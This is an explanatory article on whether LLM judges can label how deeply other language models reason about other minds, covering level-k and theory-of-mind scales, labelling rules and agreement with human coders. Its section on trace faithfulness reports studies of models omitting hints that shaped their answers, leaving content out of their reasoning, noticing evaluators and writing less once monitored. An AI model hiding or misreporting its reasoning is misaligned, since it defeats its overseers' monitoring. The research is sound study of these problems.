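# LLM judges of reasoning depth: can one language model reliably label how deeply another reasons about other minds?

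## Reasoning levels and how a language model is used to label them

Reasoning depth, or recursion depth, is the number of nested steps a reasoner takes in modeling how others reason. A driver who expects an oncoming driver to swerve has taken one step. If she expects him to keep straight because he expects her to swerve, she has taken two. Economists have measured this depth in people since the 1990s, mostly with simple games played for money, and in recent years they have given the same games to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before they answer. Someone then has to read the trace and decide how deep the reasoning goes. Increasingly, a second language model does this job. It is called an LLM judge, and it receives the text with instructions and returns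 a label or score. The model whose reasoning it labels is called the subject model.

### Level-k

Most studies of strategic games use a scale called level-k. A level-0 player does not reason about others and either picks at random or takes whatever option stands out. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and best-responds, which means choosing the action with the highest payoff if that assumption is true. In general, a level-k player best-responds to level k−1. The definition does not fix how level-0 players behave, so anyone who uses the scale must specify what a non-strategic player would do in the game being studied. A different choice can change the actions expected at every higher level.

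The classic test is the beauty contest, named after John Maynard Keynes's remark about newspaper competitions in which readers had to pick the face that other readers would prefer. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play a version in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Level-0 players choose at random, so their average is 50. If the fraction is two thirds, a level-1 player expects that average and names two thirds of it, about 33. Level 2 names two thirds of 33, which is 22, and level 3 names 15. The level-k choice is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. Everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own). In the first round of the sessions with fractions of one half and two thirds,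 nobody chose 0, and almost half of the choices were close to level 1 or level 2. Only 6 to 10 percent were at level 3 or beyond.

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a second game, designed to make the levels easier to identify. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The natural level-0 request is 20, the largest sum. A request of 19 earns 39 shekels against a request of 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19. A level-2 player undercuts that by asking for 18, and a level-3 player asks for 17.

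| Level | Beauty contest, two thirds of the average | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 33 | 19 |
| 2 | 22 | 18 |
| 3 | 15 | 17 |

This also works when a player is unsure what the other will request. Suppose she thinks that a share q of players will ask for 19 and the rest for 20. Asking for 18 then earns 18 + 20q on average, and asking for 19 earns 19 + 20(1 − q). Asking for 18 earns more than asking for 19 when q is above 52.5 percent.

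Of the 108 economics students who played this version in Tel Aviv, 12 percent asked for 19, 30 percent for 18 and 32 percent for 17. Arad and Rubinstein then asked them to explain their choice on the back of the form, and a research assistant sorted the explanations. Most of those who had asked for 17, 18 or 19 gave a level-k argument. A request of 11 corresponds to level 9, but the students who asked for 11 to 16 often described their number as a guess, and only one of them reported as many as four steps of reasoning. Labeling students by their number alone would have classed some guessers as very deep reasoners, so it is useful to read their explanations too.

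Cognitive hierarchy models change one assumption of level-k models. A player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution, rather than all exactly one level below. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which a step-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to be at step 0 and 60 percent at step 1. In the beauty contest, this player expects an average of 40 and chooses about 27, while a level-2 player would choose 22.

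Papers do not all number the levels the same way. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) starts at 1 for a player who does not anticipate others, so its level 2 is level 1 in the table above. A judge using one convention and a researcher using the other would differ by one level on every trace.

### Theory-of-mind order and the length of a calculation

Psychologists have their own scale, called theory-of-mind order. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others, and *EnactToM* (2026), a test of that ability for AI agents, traces research on it back to the question of whether chimpanzees have it. The order is the number of nested mental states in a thought. "She wants the window seat" contains one, and "she believes that I want the window seat" contains two. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) describes the second order as thinking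 about what a partner might be thinking about oneself.

The two scales are related, and Nagel herself described her players as holding zero-order, first-order or second-order beliefs. A player's level and order can still differ, because a level requires a starting point and a best response at every step, while an order requires neither. A player who thinks "she believes that I want to win" and then names her own favourite number has had a second-order thought and made a level-0 choice. The order also depends on which beliefs are counted. The level-2 player in the 11–20 game believes that the other player expects a request of 20. That makes two beliefs if the player's own counts, as it does for Nagel, and one if only the mental states attributed to someone else count.

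In writing about AI, "reasoning depth" often means the length of a proof or calculation, which neither scale measures. A trace that takes a page to work out the payoff of all ten possible requests against an opponent who asks for 20 is still at level 1, while a single sentence can reach level 2. In *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, Bayer and Renou (2016) tried to isolate people's logical ability by using a puzzle about hat colours and controlling for what subjects believed about each other's rationality. Their subjects managed two to three iterations on average, more than earlier studies of the same game had suggested without that control. A low level in an ordinary game may therefore reflect a low opinion of the other players' rationality as much as any limit on the reasoner's own ability.

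### What a judge receives and returns

Human coders work from a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules and examples for assigning it. Çelebi and Penczynski (2025), in *Using LLMs for Classification of Text Messages from Experiments*, turned such codebooks into instructions for a model. One of them covers an experiment in which teams vote as members of a jury after seeing a coloured ball that hints at the right verdict. A level-0 team votes without any relevant reason. A level-1 team follows the colour it saw, and a level-2 team takes into account that the other teams will follow theirs. Under this codebook, a message that opens with a level-1 argument and moves on to a level-2 one is labelled level 2.

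A full prompt of this kind, as Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, lay it out, contains a statement of the task, a description of the game, the theory of levels, the definition of each label and, usually, worked examples. The text to be labelled follows. The judge returns its label in a fixed format that a program can read. Here is an invented trace from the 11–20 game:

> The obvious request is 20, because it is the most I can get for certain. The other player will expect me to take it and will ask for 19 to collect the bonus. So I should ask for 18, which gives me 38 if I am right.

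The correct label is level 2, which the judge might return as `{"level": 2}`. The trace starts from 20 and applies two best responses, one attributed to the other player (19) and one of its own (18). A careless judge might answer 3 by counting the requests mentioned, or 1 by counting only the step attributed to the opponent.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, gave their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, a narrower task. It saw the rules of the game and the trace, but neither the description of the opponent nor the action that the subject model submitted. It was told not to assign levels, only to copy out the numbers stated in the trace, each with a word-for-word quotation. Ordinary code then worked out the level. For the invented trace, such a judge would report that the writer expects a request of 19, and the code would recognise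 19 as the level-1 request and add one to get level 2. A program can check each quotation against the trace, and the label doesn't depend on the judge understanding what level 2 means. However, the method needs a stated number that belongs to exactly one level, so Zhang and Sarkar ran it on games modified for the purpose. It would not work on looser arguments, like those of the jury teams, which contain no such number.

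Under either design, the label describes stated depth, the depth of reasoning expressed in the model's words. Stated depth may differ from the depth implied by the model's action (enacted depth) and from the depth of the process inside the model (computed depth).

### Why researchers use judges, and what they want the labels for

Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, say that coding a data set of reasonable size by hand takes months and costs many thousands of dollars. Their own coding by language models cost less than a fifth as much as the coding by research assistants. In 19 economics journals, they found only 96 articles from 2000 to 2025 that measured the content of free-form messages, and they suspect that the expense has held back such research. On their most demanding task, Çelebi and Penczynski used a November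 2023 version of GPT-4 to label 100 messages in 24 minutes for $3.40.

Language models also produce far more text than human subjects do. The jury experiment supplied 493 messages with agreed labels, many a sentence or two long. Zhang and Sarkar ran about 3,200 trials with each of four subject models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B), which produced nearly 13,000 traces. Few research budgets could pay two people to read them all.

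One use for the labels is to compare models with people. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, played the 11–20 game 1,000 times with each of eight models between February and April 2024. The more advanced models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly asked for 20 or 19, which indicates shallower reasoning than the 17 that people choose most often. Kader and Lee tested later models that reason before answering. In the beauty contest, OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 4 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, reached higher levels than human subjects. All these models are older than the strongest of December 2026. Both comparisons also infer the level from the number the model chose, and as with the students who guessed, that number may not reflect the reasoning behind it. Researchers label the traces to try to find out how a model arrived at its number.

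The other motive is a worry about exploitation. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on deception between artificial agents, starts from the formal result that an agent that models others to a lower depth cannot correctly infer the intentions of a deeper one. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) simulates a trust game in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. A trustee who reasoned one level deeper than the investor exploited the investor, while an investor who reasoned deeper than the trustee saw through the deception and invested less. Once the investor was at level 4, further levels made little difference to how the two behaved. Kader and Lee extend the concern to markets, where people with a better model may be able to exploit those who rely on a less sophisticated one. This is an extrapolation, since the simulated agents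 had their depth set by hand.

A higher reasoning level is not always better. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) argues that cooperation often needs only shallow modelling of others, that deep modelling in a cooperative task can create false suspicions of harm, and that there may be no single correct depth when partners differ. For example, the average first choice in Nagel's two-thirds sessions was 36.7, and two thirds of that is about 24, so a level-2 player would have done well and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

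### Reliability, validity and agreement beyond chance

Reliability is whether repeated or independent labelling gives the same result. Validity is whether the label measures what it is said to measure. A judge that simply counted the requests mentioned in each trace would be perfectly reliable and would still give the wrong level. Language models fall somewhat short even on the first count: Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies that ran the same prompt on the same items 30 to 50 times and saw 8 to 12 percent of the labels change. (Baranski and colleagues use "reliable" more broadly, for coding by a model that can stand in for coding by people.)

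The obvious measure of agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. It flatters them when one label is much more common than the rest, because two labellers who both favour that label will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each labeller kept to its own overall proportions but assigned labels without regard to the text. Suppose that a human coder and a judge label 100 traces as follows (the numbers are invented):

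| | Judge: level 1 | Judge: level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: level 1** | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| **Human: level 2** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The judge and the human coder agree on 91 of the 100 traces, so pₒ is 0.91. By chance they would agree on level 1 with probability 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893 and on level 2 with probability 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003, which makes pₑ 0.896. Kappa is then 0.014 / 0.104, or about 0.13. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, and researchers usually read values above 0.6 as substantial agreement. The low figure is fair because the judge found only one of the five traces that the human coder placed at level 2. If the two levels had been equally common, the same 91 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.82.

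Real depth labels are lopsided in this way. The human coders put 49 percent of the jury messages at level 1 and 1 percent at level 3. A judge that never returned level 3 would lose only one percentage point of raw agreement but would miss all the deepest messages.

Basic kappa compares two labellers and gives every disagreement the same weight, so confusing level 1 with level 2 counts as much as confusing level 1 with level 5. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It accepts any number of labellers, allows missing labels, and can weight each disagreement by its distance on the scale. The weighted form is usually better for an ordered scale such as level-k. If larger errors carry nearly all the weight, though, a judge that is consistently one level off can still get a high score.

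## What a depth label can refer to

Suppose that a subject model plays the beauty contest with a fraction of two thirds and writes this invented trace:

> Most will say 50, so clever people say 33, and someone who sees that says 22. I pick 33.

In the trace, the model explains why someone might name 22, the level-2 choice, but it submits 33, the level-1 choice. A judge could defend either label, so a researcher has to decide what the label should describe.

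### Stated, enacted and computed depth

Enacted depth comes from the action alone, so 33 gives level 1. The inference works only if each level has its own action. Zhang and Sarkar point to a negotiation game in which different levels take the same action. In a simplified version, two players claim shares of ten items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player's best response is to claim four. A level-2 player's best response to four is to claim six, the same as the level-0 player.

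The inference also depends on the assumed level-0 choice. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the 11–20 game with the ten amounts in a row of boxes and a bonus for picking the box just to the left of the other player's. The rightmost box holds 20, the one beside it holds 11, and the amounts rise from there to 19 at the far left. Starting from 20, it takes nine steps of undercutting to reach 19. Many subjects chose 19, and any who did so only because it is a large sum still have an enacted depth of 9.

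A low level can also reflect a low opinion of the other players, and the trace above begins with what "most" people will say. If 95 percent of the others say 50 and 5 percent say 33, the average is 49.15, and two thirds of that is 32.8, so the best whole number is 33 even for a player who understands the argument for 22. (The best choice falls to 32 once more than about 7 percent say 33.)

Computed depth is harder to measure. Two models could produce this trace word for word through different computations. One might multiply 50 by two thirds, work out the next step and set it aside because few players will get that far. The other might retrieve 33 as a common answer to a well-known puzzle and write the explanation that usually goes with it. Their computed depths would differ, but the judge would receive the same text from both and have no basis for labelling them differently. From text alone,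 even a better judge could measure only stated depth, and it might get that wrong. Evidence about computed depth has to come from other methods, such as altering the trace to see whether the answer changes or examining the model's internal activity.

### Highest, minimum and used level

Stated depth needs a rule too, because a text can contain several levels at once. For the trace above, three plausible rules give these labels:

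| Rule | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level mentioned | 2 | The trace derives 22 |
| Minimum level the text requires | 1 | The writer clearly responds to 50, but not clearly to the players who say 33 |
| Level used for the choice | 1 | The writer picks 33 |

Wang and colleagues used the minimum rule with human coders. Their subjects played in teams of two, and each sent their teammate one message defending a proposed number. Research assistants who knew the level-k model first read the messages without seeing the proposed numbers and asked of each, "What is the minimum level of reasoning that this statement clearly exhibits?" The instructions warned them not to assign high levels easily. They saw the numbers only after finishing this step, and then recorded an upper bound, the highest level consistent with both the message and the number. They could leave a field blank if the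 message did not support an inference.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the opposite instruction, which was to report the highest level of theory of mind in the trace, "even if lower levels are also present". The traces came from a game in which two models, each with an assigned profession, try to choose the same word without communicating. The prompt also includes the word the model chose, and the list of permitted labels has no entry for "cannot tell".

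The worked examples in that prompt show how generous the rule can be. In one, a model playing a tailor supposes that its partner, a surgeon, will try to think a step ahead and anticipate the tailor's assumptions. The model then picks "fabric", the word tied to its own trade. The example assigns the top level because of the one sentence about the surgeon, although a separate field marks the reasoning as inconsistent with the facts of the game. Another example gives credit for a reference to "shared understanding", even though its note calls the reference ill-placed.

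*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of coordination games, gives its judge a third instruction, to extract the main strategic reasoning that the model used. This is closer to the last row of the table, although the word "main" leaves the judge to decide which of several arguments determined the model's decision.

The disagreement is about whether a step of reasoning counts if the writer mentions it but does not use it to decide anything. Wang and colleagues allow a level-0 player to consider what others will do, so long as the player does not best-respond to it. "Clever people will say 33, but my favourite number is 74" is therefore level 0. Their codebook is less clear about higher levels. It defines a level-1 player as one who does not realise that others are strategic, and a level-2 player as one who realises this and responds to it. The writer of the invented trace realises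 it but does not clearly respond, so neither definition fits. Extending the level-0 principle to this case gives level 1, but a coder who put more weight on the word "realise" could answer 2. A codebook for traces should include a case like this among its examples.

The minimum level can also differ from the level of the action. A player who writes "People will say about 33, so I pick 22" makes the standard level-2 choice, but the text requires only level 1, because the player may have guessed 33 without supposing that anyone calculated it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues' coders also recorded the number from which each player's reasoning started. It averaged about 58 in their beauty contest, and a level-1 player who starts there picks 38.

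Each rule suits a different purpose. The highest level mentioned shows whether a model can put a given argument into words. The minimum avoids giving credit for vague phrases, and the level used is the most relevant for predicting behaviour. The highest-level rule will tend to favour models that write a lot, because a long trace has more room than a two-sentence message to raise an idea and drop it. Researchers also cannot compare labels made under different rules. If they labelled people's messages by the minimum and models' traces by the highest level, the models could seem to reason more deeply even if both reasoned in the same way.

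### How the two scales come apart

A judge must also know whether to count levels or theory-of-mind orders. Rocca and colleagues score a trace at 0 if it predicts the other player's behaviour without attributing any mental state, and at 2 if it describes what the other player thinks about the writer. Applied to the beauty contest, their definitions would give these results:

| Sentence | Level-k | Theory-of-mind order |
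|---|---|---|
| "Most will say 50, so I say 33." | 1 | 0 |
| "They expect an average of 50 and will say 33, so I say 22." | 2 | 1 |
| "They expect me to say 50 and will say 33, so I say 22." | 2 | 2 |

In the first two rows, the order is one below the level. Wang and colleagues' codebook has a similar gap. A level-2 player needs only a belief about how many others are at level 0 and how many are at level 1, and beliefs about other people's beliefs first matter at level 3. The last row shows that no fixed correction can convert one scale into the other, because its strategic argument and numbers are the same as in the row above, but the expectation is now about the writer, which raises the order by one.

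Counting verbs such as "know" and "think" doesn't determine the order either. Among Rocca and colleagues' examples, "The surgeon knows I'm a tailor and I know they're a surgeon" scores 1, because neither piece of knowledge is about the other. A trace in which the partner knows that the writer is aware of the partner's profession scores 2, because the partner's knowledge is about what the writer knows.

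### The case against counting nested beliefs

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that even a correct count of nested beliefs is a poor measure of higher-order theory of mind. It criticizes the standard kind of test question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is, which names four layers of belief. If all four people watched the cake's last move together, and each knows that the others were watching, the answer is wherever the cake went. A respondent can then answer correctly by tracking that one event, without keeping the four perspectives apart.

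They propose a measure called effective order. Take the question "Where does Ann think Bo thinks the cake is?" and break it into its successive parts: where Ann thinks the cake is, and where Ann thinks Bo thinks it is. For each part, find the latest event in the story that settles the answer. The effective order is the number of different events found:

r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}| ≤ k

Here k is the number of nested beliefs in the question, and sⱼ is the event that settles the part containing the first j beliefs. If Ann and Bo together watch the cake go into the fridge and nothing else happens, that event settles both parts and r is 1. If Bo then leaves and Ann moves the cake to a cupboard, the move settles what Ann thinks, while the first event still settles what Ann thinks Bo thinks. Now r is 2, which equals k, so the question has what You et al. call full effective order.

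Few questions in the existing tests do. You and colleagues examined the hardest published questions in three of them:

| Test | Nested beliefs | Questions | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Another weakness of Hi-ToM is that for 85 percent of its fourth-order questions, the correct answer is the object's final location or matches the answer to a shorter version of the question.

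You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions that all have full effective order and gave them to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 73.5 percent at first order to 20.0 percent at fourth. GPT-6 Sol did best at fourth order, with 32.5 percent.

Those scores alone do not show that nesting counts are misleading, since the scores might have fallen simply because the questions got harder. A better test is to compare the full-order questions with controls that have as many nested beliefs but allow a shortcut. At fourth order, human participants answered 41.7 percent of the controls correctly but only 6.7 percent of the full-order questions. This was a small pilot with three stories that participants could not reread, so some of the difficulty may have come from remembering them. GPT-6 Sol also did better on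 the controls, but by a smaller margin. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, clearly did better on the controls at orders two to four. The other three frontier models did badly on both kinds of question, so the comparison shows little about them.

There is good evidence that shortcuts can inflate scores, but weaker evidence that difficulty rises with effective order. Average accuracy barely changed between second order (44.6 percent) and third (43.6), and it rose slightly at fifth (21.9). You et al. suggest that the rise may come from how they built the questions, in which the deepest belief tends to depend on one of the earliest events, so a model that names an early location may be right by luck.

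Effective order also does not determine how to label a trace, because it is a property of a question and its story. Like the minimum rule for human coders, it gives the least that a correct answer requires, and a respondent may work through all four perspectives when one event would have been enough.

For judges, the critique applies most strongly to theory-of-mind order. A model that writes "she knows that I know that she knows the rules" has nested three pieces of knowledge, but one public announcement of the rules supports them all. The critique applies less to level-k labels, because each further step in the beauty contest normally leads to a new number, from 50 to 33 to 22. But once a writer has reached the equilibrium of 0, adding "and they expect that too" doesn't change the choice, and a judge that counted such phrases could raise the label without limit.

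### Whether traces describe the computation

Even a perfect label for stated depth would reveal computed depth only if the model's trace accurately described the process behind its answer. Researchers call such a trace faithful, and they have doubted that traces are faithful since soon after models began writing them.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted misleading patterns in the prompts of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they arranged the example questions so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent across the manipulations, but the models almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes into them or replaced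 them with filler text. If the answer stays the same after such a change, it probably did not depend on the altered part. Answers depended on the trace much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks the answers of larger, more capable models depended on it less.

The problem persists in models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to the answer to prompts and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent. Kambhampati and colleagues go further in a 2026 position paper, arguing that nobody should treat the intermediate text as thought. A trace can help a model reach the right answer without describing how the model reached it. Zhang and Sarkar cite the position paper for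 the observation that a model's written reasoning and its action can be logically uncorrelated.

None of these experiments measured reasoning depth, and all the models named are old. Omitting a hint is also a different failure from misreporting a level. But the method of Lanham and colleagues would be easy to apply here. A researcher could delete the clause about 22 from the invented trace and let the model continue. If it still picks 33, that clause was probably only a mention.

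The newest measurements suggest that traces are becoming less informative about the computation. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

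One of those properties is the need to write things down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. A person can do the two or three steps of arithmetic in the beauty contest much faster than that, so even the earlier models may not have needed a trace. Modelling other people differs from mathematics, and the low scores in You and colleagues' tests suggest that keeping many perspectives apart is still hard for a model that answers directly. Even so, a trace that stops at level 1 is poor evidence that the model computed nothing deeper.

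Models can also control what they write in their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the AISI tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. This result covers only explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one trace that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. Stated depth may therefore depend partly on whether the model expects a reader.

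The developers report the same trend. GPT-6 Astra's model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of the trend to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without a written trace, and reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what the trace contains. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability but expects the problem to grow as models become more intelligent.

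Training might also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards traces for carrying information about the model's output. This stage made traces easier to monitor in three models whose traces had deliberately been made less informative. A judge would benefit, because the depth stated in a trace should then predict the action better. But a trace can predict an action well and still misdescribe the steps that led to it.

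AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour would require long reasoning. Similarly, a trace judged for depth is most likely to contain the real computation when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. But the games researchers use to measure depth are mostly easy, because economists designed them for people to play in a few minutes.

### Stated depth as a measure in its own right

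Stated depth may still be worth measuring, provided researchers report it as such. Researchers who study people have long worked within the same limit. Wang and colleagues told their coders to infer only what clearly followed from the message and not to speculate about what the player might have thought. Even the upper bound in their codebook leaves open that a player reasoned further without writing it down.

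Unlike a subject model writing a trace, people have a financial incentive to explain their arguments clearly in their messages. In the design that Wang and colleagues used, which comes from earlier work by Burchardi and Penczynski, two teammates exchange messages and then each make a final decision. A computer picks one of the two decisions at random to count for the team, and the message is a player's only way to influence the partner's decision. This advantage is limited, though, because the most persuasive argument may not be the one that led the player to the number.

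Some questions are about the text itself. If a model advises a person who is about to negotiate, the person sees only the advice, not the activations, so it matters whether the advice accounts for how the other side will respond. Stated depth can also help predict actions if someone has checked that the two agree. Zhang and Sarkar check only for this agreement, comparing the depth they derive from the trace with the depth they derive from the action, and don't claim that the written reasoning caused the choice. If the trace is deeper than the action, the model described steps that it did not act on, and if the action is deeper, it reflects a step missing from the trace.

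Stated depth cannot support a claim about the limits of a model's ability. In the invented example, another researcher could check that the trace mentions level 2 and the model played level 1, but calling the model a level-2 reasoner is a claim about computed depth. Computed depth matters for the worry about exploitation because a model that writes at level 1 and computes at level 3 could take advantage of someone who trusted the label.

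## Agreement between LLM judges and human coders

Most tests of LLM judges take human labels as the correct answer, so the meaning of a test's result depends on how people produced the labels and how well they agreed with each other.

### How economists code levels

Economists usually employ two coders, who label every message independently and then meet to resolve their disagreements. In Wang and colleagues' team experiment, one pair of research assistants coded the messages from the beauty contest and another pair coded those from the 11–20 game. Each pair read 216 messages, from 72 players in three versions of the game. The coders recorded a joint label where they could agree and otherwise left the field blank.

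Wang and colleagues publish only the coders' joint labels. They don't report how often the coders disagreed before meeting, so their study provides no rate of human agreement to compare an LLM judge against.

Their tables show how much uncertainty the messages left about players' levels. The coders set no lower bound for 94 of the 432 messages. In the beauty contest with a fraction of two thirds, they gave 56 players both a lower and an upper bound, but the two were equal for only 28 of them. The share of these 56 players who reasoned at level 2 or above was 29 percent going by the lower bounds and 61 percent going by the upper bounds.

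The bounds coincided much more often in the 11–20 game, for 147 of 166 messages across its three versions, compared with 69 of 156 in the three beauty contests. One reason may be that each further step in the 11–20 game leads to a different box, while a number like 30 in the beauty contest can come from several combinations of starting point and steps. But a different pair of coders handled each game, so the difference may also arise because one pair was more cautious.

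An LLM judge that must return a single level has to pick one between the bounds. If a human coder picks a different level, neither is necessarily wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the human labels are worth matching. Players' numbers in the two-thirds beauty contest did not correlate with their choices in the reordered 11–20 game (−0.02), so the choices alone showed no sign that anyone was a consistently deep or shallow reasoner. The levels that coders read from the messages correlated between the two games at 0.26 or 0.27, depending on the bound. With so few players, neither correlation is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

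### What a codebook adds

*Much Ado about Prompting*, which Çelebi and Penczynski published in August 2026, is the main test of LLM judges on level-k labels. Their earlier paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while this one tests GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two sizes of Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. All four came out in February or March 2026 and are older than the strongest models of December.

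The judges labelled the level of reasoning in the 493 messages from the jury experiment, on a scale from 0 to 3, and in 851 messages from coordination games, on a scale from 0 to 5. In coordination games, players do best by matching each other's choices. Two human annotators had labelled each message independently over two rounds. Between rounds they learned where they had disagreed, and their pay depended on how often their labels matched. A judge's answer counted as correct if it matched the label both annotators agreed on.

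Çelebi and Penczynski varied how much of the annotators' codebook the judge received. The shortest prompt had no more than a line of instructions, such as "Classify the player's level of strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2, or 3". The full text supplied the game, the theory and the detailed definitions in 1,000 to 1,500 words. A third version added the codebook's worked examples, 13 for the jury messages and five for the coordination games. The scores below are percentages of correct labels, without extra reasoning by the judge:

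| Judge | Messages | One line | Full text | Full text and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Jury | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | Jury | 52.5 | 70.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Jury | 50.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Jury | 53.1 | 70.8 | 82.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | Coordination | 49.6 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | Coordination | 53.1 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Coordination | 43.6 | 74.6 | 77.8 |
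| Qwen 3.5 9B | Coordination | 38.8 | 64.4 | 68.2 |

With one line of instructions, the judges labeled the jury messages poorly. GPT 5.4 scored slightly below the 49 percent that a program would get by always answering "1", the most common label. With the full codebook and examples, even the smallest model scored above 80 percent. The models' scores differed more on the coordination messages, where GPT 5.4 kept a lead.

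A third task shows that the codebook matters more for levels than for everyday concepts. When the judges had to decide whether a message contained a promise, the full text raised GPT 5.4's agreement with the human coders only from 73.2 to 74.2 percent. Adding 21 worked examples then raised it to 88.2 percent. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that a model already recognises a promise but has to learn from the prompt what a level is.

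Worked examples could replace much of the prompt's other text. Adding the 13 jury examples to the one-line prompt raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 37.4 points, to about the level it reached with the full prompt. For the coordination games, five examples added 20.4 points, and the full text added another 11.6. The explanation of level-k theory also helped on the jury messages when the prompt had no detailed definitions. A description of the game alone made little difference or did harm, presumably because it covers what the players were doing but not what the judge should look for.

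Extra reasoning by the judge did not make up for missing definitions. With the one-line prompt, setting GPT 5.4's reasoning effort to high lowered its score on the jury messages by 11.5 points, to about 36 percent. The same change raised its score on the coordination messages by 19.7 points, but the full text without extra reasoning still did 11.6 points better. With the full text in the prompt, extra reasoning made no significant difference on either set. A judge without definitions may work out its own idea of a level, and that idea may have been closer to one codebook than to the other, but the study did not test this explanation.

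The presentation of the prompt mattered much less than its content. Once GPT 5.4 had the full text, adding headings and bullet points or telling the model to act as a behavioural economist made almost no difference. Paraphrasing the text changed accuracy by less than one point, and the raw codebook, including payment details for the annotators, worked about as well as the cleaned version. The smaller models were more sensitive, and a long description of the game could lower their scores. Çelebi and Penczynski propose rewording a prompt as a way to check it. If many of the labels change, the prompt probably leaves something undefined.

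### What the accuracy figures leave out

These scores include only messages on which the human annotators agreed, so GPT 5.4's 84 percent cannot show whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The article doesn't report how often the annotators agreed on the level labels. The annotators who labeled promises had no bonus for matching, and their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements.

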